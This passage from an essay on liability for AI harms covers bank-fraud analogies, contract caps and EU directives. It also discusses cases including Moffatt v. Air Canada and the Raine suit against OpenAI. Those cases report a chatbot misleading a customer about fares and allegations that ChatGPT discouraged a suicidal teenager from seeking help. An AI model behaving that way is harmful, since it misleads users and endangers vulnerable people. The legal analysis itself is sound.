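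Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses to scams involving payments abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The rule also costs payment firms an estimated £44–56 million a year in prevention and administration. If the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, its net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is higher, because fraud would have grown without the rule. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to test this.

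There is so far little sign of the carelessness that critics of such rules expect from customers once the bank will pay. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution, and even fewer because the customer had invented the scam. But banks complained that carelessness was hard to prove, and in January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew that the rule existed. The rest could not have become careless because of it, so the critics' prediction has hardly been tested.

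The British evidence also bears on the economists' reply. From October 2023 the regulator published figures on how well the largest banking groups prevented fraud and repaid victims. Customers would need this information to choose a safer bank, yet Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that banks with poor results lost more customers. Making banks pay seems to have changed their behaviour more than publishing their records did.

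### Is an AI developer like a bank?

The strongest similarity is the developer's control over the system. The developer trains the model, decides when to change it and can correct a fault once for everybody. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, which is more reliable when done in the model itself than in each product built on it. The supplier often holds the logs too. A user may have a copy of her conversation but no record of the hidden instructions or of the changes the developer made that week.

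*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reviews several economic analyses and reports that they tend to conclude that the developer is the least-cost avoider. The analyses also find that the people operating an AI system can do less to prevent harm as it becomes more autonomous, or when the developer knows more about it than they do. If so, the comparison with banks should fit agents better than it fits chatbots. These results are theoretical and depend on assumptions about what each party can do and at what cost.

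In other respects a developer is unlike a bank. A customer disputing a cash withdrawal had usually done nothing to cause it, whereas an AI user chooses her question, may supply false information and can steer the model towards a harmful answer. Deployers decide what the model is for, so the developer may not know whether an invented fact will appear in a bedtime story, where it might be harmless, or in advice on drug doses, where it might be fatal. Because a developer sells one model for many purposes, it cannot estimate its losses nearly as well as a bank, which processes payments and has a good idea of what a failed one will cost.

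Competition among AI suppliers protects deployers less than it seems to. A deployer that dislikes one model or its terms can try another, but competition did not stop British banks from harmonising their online terms, or lead any of the six AI services that Pandit and colleagues examined to promise accuracy. Competition may well make models more accurate, because users notice many errors, but it has done little for people harmed by the errors that remain.

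The comparison therefore fits some failures well and others poorly. If a model invents a product feature in answer to a plain question, the developer is in much the same position as the bank. If a company uses a general-purpose chatbot to calculate drug doses, the company made most of the relevant decisions. Many cases lie in between, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that they are hard because users know what they want the system to do but may not know how it fails, and because no single party sees how the whole system works.

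### Should deployers pay?

One answer is to hold the deployer responsible and leave it to deal with its supplier. A shop is liable when its sales assistant misleads a customer, and it should not escape that liability by replacing the assistant with a chatbot. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anybody's duty of care. The injured customer also knows whom to sue. The deployer can limit what the chatbot discusses, test it, or have a person handle difficult questions.

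This works for precautions that the deployer can take, but the deployer cannot retrain the model. In principle, it would pass the pressure on to the developer by claiming back its losses, but a liability cap limits how much it can recover. In the cold-storage example, the cap left the developer with under 5% of the loss.

Often both the developer and the deployer can help prevent losses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work to argue that any party that bears none of the losses will invest too little in preventing them. In the worked example, suppose the deployer could prevent a further €300,000 of losses a year by spending €90,000 on staff to review risky answers. It would spend the money if it bore at least 30% of the losses. The developer's threshold is 40%, so a split of 60% to the developer and 40% to the deployer gives both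 a reason to act. If the precautions were so expensive that the two thresholds added up to more than 100%, no simple split would give both a reason to act. A court would then have to ask which of them had failed to take a reasonable precaution.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes dividing responsibility along similar lines. The deployer would be liable first if it adapted an open model for its own purpose. Developer and deployer would be jointly liable if the system kept changing in response to its users. Developers could not use contracts to shift the duty to correct unlawful outcomes onto deployers or users.

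### The case for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks businesses can best divide foreseeable losses by contract. He fears that unrestricted lawsuits could halt the software industry's growth. Contracts can also reflect differences between customers that a general rule would miss. A developer could offer a florist generous cover, because little can go wrong, and share much less of a hospital's risk. If the law made the developer pay for every loss, the florist's subscription would help pay for the hospital's accidents.

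Businesses already bargain in this way. For *Risk, Reimagined*, Stanton (2025) interviewed a dozen people who negotiate commercial contracts and found that they increasingly use several liability caps in one contract. A supplier might limit its liability to one year's fees for ordinary failures and four years' fees for a data breach, with no limit for gross negligence. Sellers have good reason to want caps, because a cheap program can ruin a very expensive project, and a seller that accepted unlimited liability would have to charge a price few buyers would pay.

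But caps can also leave the supplier with very little of the loss. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Delta Air Lines estimated its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike said its contract limited what it owed Delta to "the single millions", which would be less than 2% of that. Both were large companies with lawyers, so Delta may have accepted the cap in return for a lower price, a choice that an ordinary ChatGPT user doesn't have.

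Ball does not defend today's standard terms, and he doubts that individuals and small businesses should carry all the risk. He proposes that AI systems negotiate a separate contract for each commercial customer, with developers getting protection from lawsuits in return. Using AI to negotiate would make bargaining much cheaper. He would deal with hidden information by requiring developers to publish basic facts about their models and by encouraging independent testing. Lawmakers could also set minimum terms. He accepts that his scheme alone would not cover catastrophes.

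A reader of Ball's essay replied that the hardest cases involve people who never signed anything. If an AI agent defames a business or empties a stranger's account, the victim has no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but outsiders would have no part in setting the amount. The reader added that the terms people will agree to depend on who would bear the loss without an agreement. Contracts therefore cannot replace a legal rule for these cases.

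### Would liability make developers more careful?

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models what happens when the law makes an AI developer liable for accidents in products built on its model. Liability makes safety spending more worthwhile, but it also lowers everyone's profits and so leaves less money to spend on safety. Which effect is larger depends on how accident costs arise. In one case, the developer charges deployers more for access and nobody's safety spending changes.

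Making developers liable can still improve safety even if they raise their prices. In the worked example, a developer that bore every loss could add the expected cost to its fees, but it would still make the fix, because spending €200,000 would save it €500,000. The incentive disappears only if the developer pays the same amount however safe its model is, as it would under a flat charge. An insurance premium that ignored the developer's precautions might also remove the incentive, whereas an insurer that inspected models and charged careless developers more would strengthen it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers prove very good at reducing certain harms, that is a reason to make developers more liable for them.

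Another argument for developer liability does not depend on incentives. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, takes an argument that the Californian judge Roger Traynor made about manufacturers in 1944 and applies it to AI companies. A manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across all its customers, while a single victim may be ruined. On this argument, a developer should pay even for some errors that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost. The florist would then pay a little towards the hospital's accidents, which is what Ball wants to avoid.

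## How far do courts and EU law limit these contracts?

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone injured by an AI system she never used has not accepted a liability cap or a duty to check the output. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that the Californian lawsuits against OpenAI include one over a murder-suicide, in which a ChatGPT user killed his mother and himself. Her estate is suing, and his agreement with OpenAI cannot take away that claim.

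Outsiders still have to show that the company owed them a duty and caused their loss. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's intentions and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Consumers and businesses in EU law

People who did accept the terms need a law that overrides those terms. In the EU this is mainly the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 (93/13/EEC), which each member state must turn into national law. Under the directive, a term that a consumer could not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it tilts the parties' rights and duties significantly against her. An unfair term does not bind her, but the rest of the contract normally stands.

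The directive's annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for death or injury or inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when the service is inadequate. It also covers Anderson's concern with evidence, listing terms that unduly restrict the evidence available to the consumer or give her a burden of proof that should lie with the company. Egg's clause making its own records "conclusive" looks doubtful under that entry. Yet the directive already applied in Britain when Egg used the clause, which suggests that a company can keep a doubtful term until somebody challenges it.

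The annex is only a guide, and a court must judge each term in context. Courts cannot review clear terms that define the main thing being sold. An AI company might argue that it sells text of uncertain accuracy, so a warning about errors describes the product and does not limit liability for it. That argument is weaker for a clause that caps compensation.

The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it does not cover a shop that buys access to a model, or the freelance translator in Lyon when she drafts an invoice. Courts in some countries, such as Germany, also review standard terms between businesses. But OpenAI's terms require business disputes to be heard in San Francisco, so a German court may never review them.

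### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused a refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

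In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

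Air Canada also said the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. That reasoning counts against terms requiring users to verify everything, at least when a company offers a chatbot as a guide to its own policies.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. The airline had not supplied evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped it and accepted the fare Moffatt had been quoted by telephone. Drawing that inference is one way to stop a company from gaining by withholding its records.

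The ruling leaves open whether a well-drafted clause would have protected Air Canada. The airline cited its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal a copy, so it failed to prove any defence based on them. The tribunal did not consider whether the airline could recover the money from a supplier, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

### OpenAI and Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Their *First Amended Complaint* says he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. The chat logs in the lawsuit show ChatGPT discouraging him from seeking help, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss.

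OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its main argument, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It cited its terms of use, which require a parent's consent for anyone under 18 and include a limitation of liability.

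The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025), he objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

OpenAI is using its terms both as a contract that limits what it owes and as rules that support its claim that Adam misused the product, much as a bank's rule against writing down a PIN supports a claim that the customer was careless. The contract argument is weak, because a minor in California can usually disown a contract, but the misuse argument does not depend on a binding contract. A company cannot prevent every misuse, and what a user did is relevant to what caused the harm, but it is foreseeable that a teenager will use ChatGPT without permission. OpenAI's systems also processed every message, so it was in a better position than Adam's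 parents to notice the danger.

The evidence is less one-sided than in the bank cases. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. Both sides can therefore argue from the same conversations, though the transcripts do not show how OpenAI trained or tested the model.

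In February, Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, ordered that Raine's case be coordinated with others. By 1 December the group contained 33 lawsuits and was before another judge, Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Since the 1960s Californian courts have refused to let manufacturers disclaim strict liability for defective products that injure people. If ChatGPT is a service, the families will probably have to prove negligence. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes an American ruling that treated a chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

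### Workday and the employers

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday for discrimination, and it replied that the law did not cover a software vendor.

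In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims proceed. Federal discrimination law applies to an employer's "agent" as well as to the employer, and she held that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It made no difference that software did the work instead of a person.

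Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt too, it seemed nobody would be liable.

The ruling decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). Workday still places responsibility with its customers. In November it described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Its argument has some merit, since each customer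 switches on and configures the features, and two different companies built them.

Workday has also asked the court to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age-discrimination claim. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. If Workday succeeds, each member will have to sue alone, as the British bank customers did. Members must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. A rejected applicant can hardly find out whether it did without records that Workday or the employer holds.

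Employers might try to blame the software in turn. Since October 2026 a Connecticut law has barred them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further for physical injuries. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products even if no one proves they were negligent. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, which settles for the EU the question raised in the Californian cases.

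Suppose a firm sells a health app under its own name, built on a developer's model, and a woman ends up in hospital because the app gave her the wrong dose. The firm is the manufacturer, and the developer may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. She can claim her full loss from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or authorised representative. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. A hospital that only uses a system sold under another company's brand generally doesn't count as a manufacturer, so a patient would have to sue it under other national rules.

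No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. Warnings don't make a defective product safe, and a manufacturer has to allow for foreseeable misuse, including by children. A term requiring the woman to verify every answer would therefore not defeat her claim, although a court could reduce her compensation if her own fault contributed to the injury.

She must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. The Halifax's refusal to open its systems to John Munden's expert kept its evidence out of a criminal trial. Under the new directive, a refusal like that would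 also help a claimant win.

The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut all these presumptions, so they protect her less than the American rule on disputed bank payments, which puts the burden of proof on the bank from the start.

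Companies also have defences. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. Developers would struggle to use it for invented facts in general, because they know that models produce them. The developer of the health app's model could also argue that the fault lay in the app's design or in the app firm's instructions. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls.

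The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not treat information as a product, which makes it harder to apply to chatbots. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue the same about a chatbot's answer. Someone harmed by the answer could reply that the defect lies in the system that generated it, and courts will have to choose between these arguments.

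The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a privately owned laptop, even one also used for work | Yes |
| Moffatt's overpaid air fares | No, purely financial |
| An unwanted purchase by an AI agent | No, purely financial |
| Mobley's lost job opportunities | No, discrimination alone is excluded |
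| The fish dealer's spoiled stock | No, used only for business |

Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive. Its ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person, so a liability cap can still affect how a developer and a deployer divide the cost of compensation. The directive expressly allows one such arrangement, in which a company that uses a small software firm's component agrees not to seek repayment from that firm.

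The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until the same day to pass laws implementing the directive, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Models already on sale stay under the 1985 directive unless an update changes them substantially.

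### The AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of the losses in the bottom half of the table. The Commission published it in September 2022, together with its draft of the product rules. It covered fault-based claims under national law, and both businesses and individuals could have used it. Where national law allowed, they could have claimed for discrimination or purely financial loss.

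The draft dealt with two problems of proof, the first of which was access to evidence. A court could order the developer or deployer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

The second was causation. A rejected applicant might show that a developer had failed to check its training data properly, but not that this failure caused her rejection. Under the draft, she had to prove the fault (or have the court presume it), show that it had probably influenced the output, and show that the output had caused her loss. The court would then presume the link between the fault and the output, and the company could try to rebut it. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court thought the link excessively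 difficult to prove.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Opponents, including technology companies, argued that the AI Act and the new product rules were enough and that more rules would add cost and uncertainty. Supporters such as Axel Voss, who was responsible for the draft in the European Parliament, replied that victims would now have to bring claims under differing national fault rules against companies that held the evidence. Consumer groups wanted to abolish the requirement to prove fault and had criticised the draft for keeping it.

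That criticism is fair, so the presumption of causation would have helped less than its name suggests. The disclosure rule was probably more valuable, because it would have given people like Mobley a way to look for the fault, whereas the new product rules offer disclosure only for the losses they cover.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets safety duties for AI systems, mostly by role, but gives injured people no general right to compensation. The "provider" of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must manage its risks, document it and build it to keep logs. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These duties could help claimants under the Product Liability Directive, because breaking a relevant safety requirement creates a presumption that the product is defective.

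A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in a developer's terms can therefore leave a deployer with the provider's duties but without the developer's help. One reason for the exception is that a developer can't prepare for every possible use of its model.

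Companies that supply models or other components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and help they will give the system's provider. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give businesses that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limits. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A delay would also make claimants wait longer before they could rely on a breach of those rules.

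In June 2023 the European Parliament had voted to go further and regulate the contracts themselves. Its version of the Act would have made unfair terms unenforceable when a company imposed them on a small firm or start-up supplying or building high-risk AI. Examples included terms excluding liability for gross negligence or shifting the Act's fines onto the other party. The clause was dropped in negotiations with the member states. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule, but only for terms about data. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on a large developer's model can therefore demand technical information under the AI Act, but must rely on national contract law to challenge the developer's liability cap.
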